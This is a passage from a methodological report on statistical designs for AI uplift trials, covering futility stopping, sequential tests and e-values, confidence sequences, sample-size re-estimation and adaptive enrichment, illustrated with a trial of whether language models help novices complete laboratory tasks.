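A futility rule reduces power by stopping trials that would have succeeded. *Futility analyses for the MCP-Mod methodology based on longitudinal models* (2024) calls the probability of this mistake the power loss. The table gives the results for a trial of 152 people with one look at the halfway point. The calculations assume that, if there is uplift, the true rates equal the planning rates. They use the normal approximation and leave out early stopping for benefit.

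| Stop halfway if | Chance of stopping with no uplift | Chance of stopping with planned uplift | Power | Expected number of people with no uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power under the planned effect is below 20% | 28% | 0.4% | 90% | 131 |
| The arm with models is behind | 50% | 2% | 89% | 114 |
| Predictive power with a flat prior is below 20% | 71% | 7% | 87% | 98 |
| Conditional power under the current trend is below 20% | 77% | 9% | 85% | 93 |

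The rule based on the planned effect barely reduces power, but it lets most useless trials continue. The current-trend rule stops about three-quarters of useless trials but lowers power by about five percentage points. This loss grows quickly with more looks. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that using the current-trend rule at six equally spaced looks cuts power from 90% to 69%.

Stopping for futility doesn't create false positives, because a trial stopped this way never ends in a claim of uplift. It can prevent some, since a few of the stopped trials would have produced a false positive if they had continued. With the current-trend rule, alpha falls from 5% to about 4.1%.

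Researchers can leave that alpha unused or use it to recover some power. If the rule is non-binding, they calculate the critical value as if the rule didn't exist, so they can continue past the futility boundary without raising the false-positive rate above 5%. If the rule is binding, they must stop at the boundary, but they can lower the final critical value from 1.645 to about 1.54, which recovers about one of the five lost points of power. If they used the lower value but ignored the rule, the false-positive rate would be about 6.2%. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) warns that the agency will probably treat a trial that continues past a binding futility boundary as having failed to show efficacy, whatever its final result.

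Ortega-Villa and colleagues advise against reclaiming the alpha because monitoring committees rarely treat futility boundaries as strict rules. A non-binding rule also suits uplift studies better. A team may have good reasons to continue, such as intermediate results that suggest the models are helping, and keeping that option reduces power by only one percentage point.

### Why an interim result may be poor

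The arm with models may have a low success rate because the task is too hard for everyone or because participants need more time, not necessarily because the models are useless.

If the models have no effect on a task of reasonable difficulty, both arms will have plenty of successes at similar rates, and more participants would make it clearer that the difference is small. Ortega-Villa and colleagues describe an example of this, the AIDSVAX trial of an HIV vaccine. The trial had more than 5,000 participants, estimated a vaccine efficacy of 6%, and reliably showed that the vaccine didn't work.

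When the task is too hard, few participants in either arm succeed, and the trial may be unable to answer its original question. Ortega-Villa and colleagues call this operational futility. Their example is ACTIV-4B, a trial of treatments to prevent clotting in outpatients with COVID-19. Its designers expected 4–8% of controls to have a serious event, but only five of the first 558 people who started treatment had one. The trial stopped because it could not have reached a reliable conclusion. Completion rates at Active Site were low for a different reason, but they caused the same statistical problem.

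To tell these cases apart, researchers can repeat the original power calculation with the observed success rate, combined across arms so that they don't learn which arm is ahead. If the revised power is low, a null result will be weak evidence about the model. Hong and colleagues, for example, had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and only 73% to detect a tripling. A team with low revised power might make the task easier or enlarge the trial.

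If participants need more time to finish the task, many will still be working on it at the interim analysis, and a final outcome of success or failure won't capture their progress. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) warns that a strict futility rule can end a trial before a late treatment effect has time to emerge.

An interim look is especially hard to time when everyone starts together. At Active Site, participants could keep trying until the last day, so the team could not record anyone as having failed before then. The estimated median time to succeed at cell culture was 31 days for people with models and 45 days for controls, and participants had to succeed at it before they could attempt virus production. A look after four weeks would probably have found almost no completions in either arm, and counting unfinished attempts as failures would not have given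 the team a sound basis for stopping. The FDA's E20 draft notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when enrolment is fast compared with the time needed to assess the outcome.

Enrolling people in successive cohorts avoids the worst of this problem, because the first cohort can finish before the researchers look at the data. But this doesn't help if eight weeks is too short for most novices.

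### Intermediate steps

A futility rule based only on final completion could mislead, as Active Site's intermediate results show. The models arm had one fewer completion than the control arm, but it was ahead at all 22 tracked steps except final success in molecular cloning. For each of the four tasks after micropipetting, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that access to models helped people get further.

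They had also preregistered a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of transfer to fresh containers instead of three. The table shows the share of people who reached each milestone.

| Task | Internet only | With models | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 65% | 75% | 0.10 |
| Molecular cloning | 24% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 0.61 |
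| RNA quantification | 9% | 18% | 0.08 |

None of these differences is significant, and the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones and the same people attempted all the tasks. Models may also help people start a task without helping them finish it, which matters less for misuse. Still, the pattern is more consistent with a modest benefit that rarely led to completion than with no benefit.

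A futility rule can use this kind of information. The standard calculation of conditional power includes only people whose final outcomes are known. Methods in *Improving interim decisions in randomized trials by exploiting information on short-term outcomes* (2019) and *Interim analysis incorporating short- and long-term binary endpoints* add earlier outcomes from people who have not finished. To use these methods in an uplift study, researchers would need to know how well each step predicts final success. The Active Site trial had only nine completions, so it offers little data for estimating this.

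A simpler rule is to stop for futility only if conditional power is low and the models arm is no further ahead on the milestones than the control arm. The trial would stop early less often, but it would also be less likely to stop just because the last step was too hard.

### Futility is not evidence of safety

Low conditional power means that the trial is unlikely to produce a significant result. It doesn't mean that the uplift is small, because a trial with too few participants or too hard a task can have low conditional power even when the model helps a great deal.

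To support a reassuring claim, researchers need an upper confidence limit below the smallest uplift that would worry them. In the example, the estimated difference is −2.6 points, and an approximate 95% interval has an upper limit of about 10 points. The data therefore rule out the planned uplift of 21.6 points, but not an uplift of 9 points or a tripling of the completion rate.

Several published rules are closer to this standard. Ortega-Villa and colleagues describe a group of trials of the blood thinner heparin for COVID-19, which could stop if there was at least a 95% probability that the odds ratio was below 1.2. They also describe a rule from Freidlin and colleagues, in which monitoring begins once any result in the wrong direction would make the 95% interval exclude the planned effect. With 90% power and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, monitoring begins after 45% of the information has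 been collected. But the planned effect is often much larger than the smallest worrying one, so excluding it may still leave worrying effects possible.

If 18.8% of people succeed, a trial would need about 262 people per arm to have a 90% chance of ruling out a 10-point uplift when there is no uplift. That is more than three times the size of the Active Site trial. Researchers who check the upper limit on uplift at several looks also need a separate error allowance, because each look is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe.

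Even a low upper limit can mislead if the task is too hard. If each arm had 76 people and nobody succeeded, the upper limit would be about 5 percentage points, whichever model the team had tested. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −9.9 to 6.9 points, and that upper limit is more than the entire control success rate. A model might help much more on an easier task or when people have more time. Researchers should therefore report limits for both the difference and the ratio, and claim no important uplift only if enough controls succeeded for the task to reveal one. Even then, the claim covers only the tested model, because a null result doesn't limit how much a stronger successor could help.

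Medical trial reports often leave out what readers need to judge a futility decision. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the studies it examined claimed futility without giving statistical details. Eleven reported conditional power, but only two of those stated which future effect they had assumed. In an uplift study, this omission could lead a developer to present a stopped trial as evidence that its model is safe.

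### When to stop more readily

A rule that stops trials more readily is easiest to justify when the money and laboratory space it frees can go to testing a newer model. Suppose that one in five tested models gives the planned uplift, and a laboratory can enrol 1,520 people in total. With the planned-effect rule from the power table, it could test about 11 models and would detect uplift in 2.0 of them on average. With the current-trend rule, it could test nearly 15 and would detect uplift in 2.5. Each trial under the current-trend rule is more likely to miss a real effect, but the laboratory detects more real effects in total because it tests more models.

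This calculation assumes that the savings pay for another trial and that the task is suitably difficult. If the first trial stopped because almost nobody could finish the task, the next one will probably stop for the same reason unless the team changes the task or allows more time.

The case for stopping early is weaker when a single trial will decide whether to release a model. If the trial misses substantial uplift, the developer may leave out safeguards that the model needs. For open-weight models, the mistake may be impossible to correct. A later trial of a stronger model might reveal the risk, but only after people had been using the first model for months. Keeping the missed-uplift rate at 10% instead of 15% is therefore worth paying for laboratory time that might be wasted.

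A laboratory that screens many models could therefore use a predictive-power rule or a fairly aggressive beta-spending function, and report a futility stop as inconclusive. For a release decision, a non-binding rule based on the planned effect is safer, with the milestones and the combined success rate as additional checks. If such a trial stops for futility, the developer should base its safeguards on the upper confidence limit.

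## Monitoring after every participant

Alpha spending lets researchers change when they look at the data, but they still have to plan a maximum sample size, and the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. These conditions are awkward for a study that scores several people a day and could lose access to its model at any time. Other tests keep the false-positive rate at or below alpha however often researchers look and whatever their reason for stopping. The simplest developed from the method Abraham Wald devised for inspecting military supplies.

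### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

After each result, researchers calculate the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of all the data so far if the planned uplift is real, divided by their probability if there is no uplift. The trial continues until the ratio reaches an upper limit $A$, which means uplift, or a lower limit $B$, which means none. Wald's approximate limits are

$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

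With an alpha of 0.05 and 90% power, the upper limit $A$ is 18 and the lower limit is 0.105. Any sequence of results ending at the upper limit is at least $A$ times as probable with the planned uplift as without it, so the chance of correctly declaring uplift is at least $A$ times the chance of falsely declaring it. If those chances are 0.90 and 0.05, $A$ can be at most 0.90/0.05 = 18. The limits are approximate because the likelihood ratio usually jumps past them.

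To compare two arms, Wald took participants in pairs, one from each arm. Suppose researchers expect 20% of controls and 40% of people with a model to succeed. In 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs, only the person with the model succeeds, and in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, only the control does. Among pairs with different outcomes, the person with the model therefore succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no uplift. A pair in which only the person with the model succeeds multiplies the ratio by 0.73/0.50, or 1.45. A pair in which only the control succeeds multiplies it by 0.55, and a pair with equal outcomes leaves it unchanged.

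| Pair | Who succeeds | Multiply by | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Model only | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | Neither | 1 | 1.45 |
| 4 | Model only | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| 5 | Control only | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Model only | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| 7 | Both | 1 | 1.68 |
| 8 | Model only | 1.45 | 2.44 |

After 16 people, the data favor uplift by 2.4 to 1, so the trial continues. The trial could reach a positive result after eight pairs at the earliest, if only the person with the model succeeded in every pair.

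A trial with a single analysis would need 86 people per arm. Wald's test needs 50 to 60 pairs on average, both when the planned uplift is real and when the success rate is 20% in both arms. But it has no maximum sample size, and if the uplift is real, about one trial in six would still be running after 86 pairs.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if there is no uplift. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains it as the result of a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fixed share of her money on the model before each pair. If there is no uplift, the bets are fair and she gains nothing on average. With the best stake for the planned rates, her money exactly equals the ratios in the table. The multipliers 1.45 and 0.55 average 1, as a fair bet requires.

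The running product of such bets is a test martingale. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often it can become large. If $E_n$ is the product after $n$ pairs and there is no uplift,

$$\Pr(E_n\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has $20. The game is fair, so her expected money when she stops is still at most $1. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, those wins alone would bring her expected money above $1. A team that declares uplift only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if it checks after every pair.

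Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this is Wald's test without the lower limit. Without that limit, the trial has a $\beta$ of zero given enough participants, so the upper limit rises from 18 to 20.

They also show that e-values and adaptive designs are formally equivalent, so a team can stop betting at any point and run one ordinary test on new participants, with a significance level of alpha times the current e-value. Suppose the e-value is 4 when the provider announces that it will withdraw the model, and the team has time for 30 more pairs. If the planned uplift is real, the e-value has roughly a 60% chance of reaching 20 in that time, while a single test of the 30 new pairs at the 20% level would have about 81% power. The team must switch before it sees any of the new results.

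### Safe tests for two proportions

Wald's version ignores pairs with equal outcomes. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, derive an e-value that uses every pair. With expected rates $p_M$ and $p_C$, and outcomes $y_M$ and $y_C$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, each pair multiplies the total by

$$\frac{p_M^{\,y_M}(1-p_M)^{1-y_M}\;p_C^{\,y_C}(1-p_C)^{1-y_C}}{p_0^{\,y_M+y_C}(1-p_0)^{2-y_M-y_C}},\qquad p_0=\frac{p_M+p_C}{2}.$$

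For rates of 40% and 20%, the multiplier is 1.52 if only the person with the model succeeds, 0.57 if only the control does, 0.89 if both do and 0.98 if neither does. The eight pairs in the table would give 2.63 instead of 2.44. Whenever the two arms have the same success rate, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the false-positive guarantee is exact even with very few successes.

Inaccurate planned success rates can't cause extra false positives, but they can make the test useless. If models had doubled the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's controls, Turner and colleagues' e-value, set for the much higher planned rates, would not have grown on average. Both people would have failed in 81% of pairs, and each double failure would have reduced the e-value by about 2%. Wald's version would have needed about 280 pairs on average.

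Turner and colleagues' remedy is to start with a prior distribution for the two rates and update it after each pair. Each bet uses only earlier results, so the guarantee still holds. In their simulations with 80% power, this version needed about as many participants on average as a fixed trial using Fisher's exact test, although some trials ran longer.

The order of participants can also change the result. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalysed a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery with 100 patients per treatment, simulating the order of arrival because the original order was unavailable. They compared an operation that had seven deaths with two others that had one death each. The highest e-value was 15.3 in the first comparison and 45.8 in the second, where the single death came after the other seven. Only the second passed their significance threshold of 40. An uplift team therefore has to fix the pairing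 in advance, for example by order of enrolment, and give everyone the same time limit. If it paired people as they finished, quick successes could enter the analysis before slow failures.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence does for estimates what Ville's inequality does for tests. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over unlimited time. The difference from ordinary intervals lies in the position of "for every $n$", as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains. If $C_n$ is the interval after $n$ pairs and $\Delta$ is the true uplift,

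$$\text{ordinary: for every } n,\ \Pr(\Delta\in C_n)\ge 0.95;$$

$$\text{sequence: } \Pr(\Delta\in C_n \text{ for every } n)\ge 0.95.$$

If researchers keep recalculating an ordinary interval, it will eventually exclude the true uplift. A 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding it. To build one, researchers calculate an e-value against each possible uplift and keep every uplift whose e-value has never reached 20. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) gives an exact method for success rates.

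The intervals in a confidence sequence are much wider than ordinary ones. In ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues' *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026), the intervals extend about 3.04 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. The corresponding figures at the last of five looks are 2.04 for O'Brien-Fleming and 2.41 for Pocock. A team would need about 2.4 times as many participants to make a confidence sequence as narrow as an ordinary interval.

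The difference can be larger when successes are rare. In the ulcer trial, with seven deaths in one group and one in the other, Sokolova and Sokolov's confidence sequence runs from −3.4 to 15.4 percentage points, while an ordinary interval would run from about 0.6 to 11.4.

### The cost in participants

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with success rates of 30% and 45%, at most 200 people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.025. They compared e-values with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary recalibrated for each schedule.

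| Looks | Power, e-value | Power, group-sequential | Average per arm, e-value | Average per arm, group-sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, evenly spaced | 69% | 87% | 154 | 150 |
| 5, at random times | 68% | 87% | 160 | 158 |
| 20, evenly spaced | 72% | 86% | 139 | 140 |

The gap in power depends on how easy the uplift is to detect. With 20 looks, e-values had 98% power to detect an increase from 10% to 30%, and the boundary had almost 100%. For an increase from 30% to 40%, e-values had 29% power and the boundary had 53%.

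When Sokolova and Sokolov checked after every pair, the e-value's power rose to 75% and the boundary's fell to 10%. They conclude that e-values are better under continuous monitoring. But their boundary had a false-positive rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%. By the normal approximation, a correctly calibrated O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have about 86% power even with continuous monitoring. The boundary probably failed because it used a z-statistic when each arm had only a few outcomes. E-values have the real advantage of being exact at small sample sizes, but the simulation doesn't show that they need fewer participants.

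The main drawback of e-values is that they require a larger maximum sample. To detect an increase from 20% to 40% with 90% power and an alpha of 0.05, a team checking an e-value after every pair would have to plan for about 130 people per arm, although it would need about 62 on average. A two-look trial with O'Brien-Fleming-type spending would need at most 86 per arm and 72 on average. Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for survival times in *The Safe Logrank Test*. Their test needed a larger planned sample than O'Brien-Fleming spending, but its average sample size was competitive.

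For a futility rule, a team can add a second e-value that tests whether uplift is at least as large as some level that matters. Sokolova and Sokolov tried this with a true difference of 3 points, a level of 10 points and up to 300 people per arm. The second e-value ruled out a 10-point difference in 54% of trials, and the upper limit of a confidence sequence did so in 14%. The comparison favors the e-value because its allowed error rate was 10%, while the confidence sequence's was 5%. Ruling out a 10-point difference by either method would be evidence that the uplift is small, whereas low conditional power would not.

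### When constant monitoring is worth it

E-values are most useful in an uplift study when people arrive one at a time, finish a short task and are scored within hours. A trial of a two-hour programming task could update its result every day and stop soon after the evidence became strong. If each person takes eight weeks to finish, dozens may already be partway through when the e-value reaches 20, so stopping saves much less.

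Monitoring after every participant is also more useful when the release date is unknown, especially if a developer's own interim results may influence when it launches the successor. Ville's inequality covers that situation because it lets the decision to stop depend on past results in any way. The team must still include every completed pair, even if the latest ones look bad. If the money runs out while the e-value is promising but below 20, the team can recruit more people when a new grant arrives.

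The more often staff see which arm is ahead, however, the more likely they are to treat participants differently. To reduce this risk, a program could calculate the e-value automatically and notify the team only when it crosses a boundary.

If all participants start together, as at Active Site, there is little to monitor, and a single analysis is enough. With 76 people per arm and the planned success rates, requiring an e-value of 20 at that analysis would have cut power from 90% to about 67%. Ter Schure and colleagues give a similar warning about five trials of an mpox drug that began independently of one another's results. Further trials were unlikely, so wider intervals would have protected against updates that were unlikely to happen.

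### Multiplying e-values across models

Researchers can also combine evidence from separate trials by multiplying their e-values. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) shows that this generally still controls error even if the results of one trial influence whether another takes place. Fisher's method for combining p-values can fail in that situation. Such influence is likely in uplift research, where a laboratory may test a successor because the first model looked worrying.

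Suppose three trials of successive models, each with new participants, produce e-values of 5, 0.8 and 6. None reaches 20, but their product is 24, so the laboratory can reject the global null hypothesis that none of the three models gives uplift. It can plan each trial for a different amount of uplift, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes.

Rejecting it does not identify the model responsible. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) points out that one trial can cause the rejection by itself if the other trials' e-values don't reduce the product too much. E-values of 40, 0.6 and 1 also multiply to 24, but nearly all the evidence then concerns the first model. A claim about a particular model has to rest on that model's own e-value and needs separate error control across the stream of model tests.

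The combined result is more informative if each new model gives at least as much uplift as the one before, because the newest model must then give some uplift. But the result does not show how large that uplift is.

Multiplying the e-values works badly when only a few of the models help. If 20% of people succeed in both arms, a typical trial with 86 pairs and the bets from the table ends with an e-value of about 0.04. The product of the other trials' e-values would then have to be almost 500 to bring the total to 20. If the number of models is fixed in advance, the laboratory can average the e-values instead. E-values of 60 and 0.04 from two models average about 30, which is enough to reject the global null. The average also remains valid if the trials share control participants, whereas multiplication generally requires independent data.

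Combining trials of a single vaccine can show early whether it works. Ter Schure and colleagues describe a collaboration that tested whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine protected healthcare workers from COVID-19. By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, interim data from two trials were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. Trials of successive AI models test different treatments, so a combined estimate would average over models and have the same problem as a current-access effect. A laboratory that combines the e-values should therefore still report each model's uplift separately.

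## Changing sample size, eligibility and allocation during a trial

Besides deciding when to stop, researchers can use interim results to change how many people they enrol, whom they enrol, and how they divide people between the arms. Such changes can rescue a trial whose planning assumptions were wrong, as Active Site's were, but they can also bias its results.

### What drug regulators expect

The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs sets out four principles: control the chance of false conclusions, produce reliable estimates, plan the trial completely in advance, and protect its integrity. The statistics blog post *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025) compares this guidance with the ICH's E20 guideline, which came five and a half years later. E20 keeps these principles and adds that an adaptive trial should fit into a wider research program.

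Under E20, the protocol of an adaptive trial should state the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of change, the rule that triggers it and the method of final analysis. Researchers should justify the design by comparing its power and expected sample size with those of simpler designs. The FDA's edition also warns against using an adaptive trial to replace exploratory work. This warning matters for uplift studies because no interim rule makes up for a pilot that misjudged how hard the task was.

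According to E20, methods that stay valid if the team departs from its planned rule are generally preferable. They suit uplift studies because a provider might withdraw a model just as the team is about to enlarge the trial.

The E20 guideline still appears to be a draft. The FDA issued it in September 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that the latest ICH assembly adopted a different guideline, on good clinical practice, and that the next assembly is in November 2026. Drug companies have praised E20 overall but object to having to justify an adaptive design, which they say takes more effort than justifying an ordinary trial (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Uplift researchers don't answer to drug regulators, but comparing an adaptive design with a simpler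 one is still worthwhile, because the simpler design is at least as good in several of the examples below.

### Re-estimating the sample size without unblinding

The safest way to correct a sample size is to look only at the success rate in both arms combined. Researchers assume a ratio between the arms' success rates, work out the rate in each arm, and repeat the original power calculation. If the combined rate is $\bar p$ and they want to detect a model that multiplies success by $R$, the rates are

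$$p_C=\frac{2\bar p}{1+R},\qquad p_M=R\,p_C.$$

Changing the sample size based on the combined rate has little effect on alpha, because that rate doesn't show which arm is ahead. E20 recommends using blinded data and writing the rule down beforehand, so that readers can be confident nobody chose the new size after seeing the comparison.

Hong and colleagues planned for a combined completion rate of 29.6% but observed 5.9%. The table shows how many people each arm would need at different combined rates, with 90% power and a one-sided alpha of 0.05. The last column holds the planned difference of 21.6 percentage points constant instead of a ratio.

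| Combined success rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect 21.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 29.6% | 88 | 73 |
| 20% | 150 | 55 |
| 12% | 279 | 35 |
| 5.9% | 613 | Impossible |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. If researchers keep the difference fixed, a lower success rate reduces the noise, so the formula gives a smaller sample size. A team using this rule would respond to an unexpectedly hard task by enrolling fewer people. Below a combined rate of 10.8%, a 21.6-point difference would require a negative success rate in the control arm. An uplift protocol should therefore fix the ratio and treat an impossible difference as a sign that the original plan has failed.

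The figure of 613 is much larger than the 347 people per arm that the first section gave for detecting a doubling. That calculation used the control arm's success rate of 6.6%, which a blinded team would not know. If the combined rate is 5.9% and models double success, only 3.9% of controls succeed, so the trial has to be larger.

### When a warning could have come

Results from a small group of participants who had finished the trial would probably have been enough to show that Hong and colleagues' planned completion rates were too high. If those rates had been right, a first group of 20 people, split equally between the arms, would have had less than a 1% chance of producing at most one completion. At the combined rate they eventually observed, the chance is about two in three.

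But Hong and colleagues released the tasks at different times and let people keep trying until the last day, so zero completions in week four could have meant either that a task was too hard or that people needed more time.

Results on the separate tasks could have given an earlier warning. Nobody can complete all three core tasks without succeeding at molecular cloning, so the completion rate cannot exceed the cloning rate. The team planned for about 72% of participants across both arms to succeed at cloning, but only 17% did. If the pilot had shown how many successes to expect by each week, staff could have compared the combined count from both arms with those numbers without learning which arm was ahead.

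Even a clear warning in week four would have been hard to act on, because everyone was already enrolled. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have taken 694 people. A laboratory that handles 153 at a time would need five rounds, or 40 weeks without a break. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the leading model would gain about 11 index points over that period. Enlarging a drug trial mainly takes more money and time, but when an uplift study is enlarged, the tested model can also become obsolete before the study ends.

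When the success rate is this low, it is better to make the task easier or give people longer, and then restart with new participants. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer study periods for the same reason. Blinded re-estimation is more useful when the assumed rate is moderately wrong. If the combined rate is 20% instead of 29.6%, a trial that recruits in cohorts could add one more cohort and finish within a few months.

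### Why enlarging a trial can inflate error

Researchers who see the results of each arm can base the new sample size on the estimated uplift. If they then analyse the data as though the size had been fixed from the start, the false positive rate may exceed the planned alpha.

Suppose the two-cohort version of the Active Site trial has no early stopping, but the team can enlarge the second cohort from 38 to 114 people per arm after seeing the first z-statistic. This would double the size of the whole trial. The table gives the chance of a false positive at the end if there is no uplift and the team uses the ordinary critical value of 1.645.

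| z after the first cohort | Second cohort of 38 per arm | Second cohort of 114 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 1.0 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 15.1% |

A larger second cohort gives the first one less weight in the final result, which helps the team if the first result was poor and hurts it if the first result was good. A team that enlarges the trial only when z is below about 1.0 therefore raises its overall false positive rate from 5% to about 6%. If the team can choose any size for the second cohort, including zero, the rate can reach 11.5%. This agrees with E20's warning that such changes can more than double the error rate.

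### Combination tests and conditional error

A combination test prevents this by fixing the weight of each cohort before the trial. With equal weights, the final statistic is

$$Z=\sqrt{0.5}\,Z_1+\sqrt{0.5}\,Z_2,$$

where $Z_2$ comes only from the second cohort. If there is no uplift, $Z_2$ has a standard normal distribution whether that cohort has 38 people per arm or 114. The critical value can therefore stay at 1.645 however the team chose the size. In exchange, people in an enlarged second cohort count for less than people in the first. With 114 per arm they make up three-quarters of the trial but carry half the weight.

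The conditional error function gives the same protection in another form. After the first cohort, the researchers calculate how likely the original plan was to produce a false positive from that point:

$$A(z_1)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\sqrt t\,z_1}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the original critical value and $t$ is the information fraction at the interim look. The investigators may then replace the rest of the trial with any other design whose own false-positive rate is at most $A(z_1)$.

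Suppose 11 of 38 people with models and 7 of 38 controls succeed in the first cohort. The pooled z is 1.08, so $A(z_1)$ is 10.6%, and the team can test the second cohort by itself at that level. If the true uplift equals the observed 10.5 points, a second cohort of 38 per arm would have about a 44% chance of a significant result, and one of 114 per arm would have about a 74% chance.

These methods protect alpha but can leave the estimated uplift biased. A team that enlarges its trial can also reach significance with a smaller effect. If the control rate is about 18%, the observed uplift has to be about 12 points with 76 people per arm, but only 8 points with 152 per arm. Under E20, researchers should decide in advance whether the smaller effect would matter, which an uplift team can do by setting a margin.

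The new sample size can also reveal the interim result, because someone who knows the rule for setting it can work backwards to the estimated uplift. This is a particular concern if a developer could use that estimate to time its next release. E20 suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that many results lead to the same one. The trade summary *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* adds that staff at trial sites could be told only that recruitment is not yet complete.

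### The promising-zone dispute

In 2011, Cyrus Mehta and Stuart Pocock proposed enlarging a trial only if its interim results fall in a "promising zone". They showed that researchers can then still use the ordinary test. This works because adding participants when z is already fairly high makes a false positive less likely, as the table of false-positive chances shows.

The zone is usually defined by conditional power under the current trend. *TAD-SIE* (Lala and Jha, 2024), a paper on a new method of choosing sample sizes, describes two versions. The first allows an increase if conditional power is at least 50%. The second has a lower limit that depends on the timing of the look and the largest size allowed, and an upper limit equal to the target power. Under the second version, the zone for the two-cohort trial with an option to double runs from 38% to 90%. The result of 11 successes against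 7 gives a conditional power of 43%, so the team would enlarge the trial.

Critics, including the statisticians Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull, have argued that researchers can usually get the same power with a smaller average sample size by planning a somewhat larger trial from the start. The two-cohort trial supports their argument. The next table compares three designs without early stopping. The promising-zone design doubles the sample size whenever the interim result is in the zone.

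| Design | Average people per arm | Power for 21.6 points | Power for 10.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 76 per arm | 76 | 90% | 46% |
| Promising zone, 76 or 152 per arm | 95–98 | 93% | 53% |
| Fixed, 98 per arm | 98 | 95% | 55% |

The larger fixed trial has slightly more power than the promising-zone design for about the same average number of people. Part of the gap is because the ordinary test is too strict for the promising-zone design, whose false-positive rate is only 4.6%. The design's main limitation is that results fall in the zone only 25% to 30% of the time. Lala and Jha also conclude that such designs add little power because so few trials meet the condition.

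The best argument for the promising zone is that a funder may be willing to pay for 152 people now and another 152 only if the first results are encouraging. A small nonprofit could find this easier to obtain than funding for 196 people at the outset. In an uplift study, though, the second payment pays for data on a model that is by then several months older.

Lala and Jha's method lets the sample grow repeatedly, whether or not the results look promising. In a test on data from a real drug trial, the setting that used the fewest people needed a median of 300–400 people and four or five rounds for 80% power. The fastest setting needed 500–700 people but only two rounds. If each round took eight weeks, the fastest setting would take 16 weeks and the other 32 to 40. A team testing a current model would often do better to pay for the extra people.

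Blinded and unblinded rules can also lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier futility example, with 2 successes in one arm and 3 in the other, the combined success rate is 6.6%, and a blinded rule designed to detect a doubling of the success rate would require more than 500 people per arm. A promising-zone rule would leave the sample size unchanged, because conditional power under the current trend is close to zero, and a futility rule might stop the trial. A protocol that includes more than one of these rules has to state which takes priority.

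### Enrolling a more promising group

Adaptive enrichment restricts later enrolment to a group that seems more likely to benefit. An uplift team might begin by enrolling anyone with little laboratory experience, then, after an interim analysis, enrol only those who are skilled with AI.

Suppose 40% of recruits are skilled at using AI and gain 20 percentage points from a model, while the rest gain 5 points. The average uplift is 11 points. If 20% of people succeed without the model, a trial of everyone needs about 265 people per arm, while a trial of only skilled users needs 86. The trial of skilled users is much cheaper to run, although the team would have to screen about 430 people to find the 172 it needs.

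The smaller trial also measures uplift only in skilled users, and its 20-point result is nearly double the true average for the public. If a team pools a mixed first cohort with an equally large second cohort of skilled users, it gets about 15.5 points, which is not the average for either population. The team should define the group in the estimand in advance and report the uplift for each group separately.

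For a misuse study, the threat model should determine who is eligible. If the concern is a determined person who has spent months learning to use AI, the trial should enroll skilled users from the start, without waiting for an interim analysis. Adaptive enrichment makes sense only when researchers care about both skilled and less skilled users and don't know whether uplift differs between them. E20 similarly calls for evidence from earlier trials or a sound scientific reason to justify singling out a group.

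The Active Site trial gives little support for selecting people by AI experience. In exploratory analyses of cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience with language models changed how much people benefited from having them (p = 0.12). People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed either. These analyses could easily have missed a real difference, since the trial was designed to compare whole arms.

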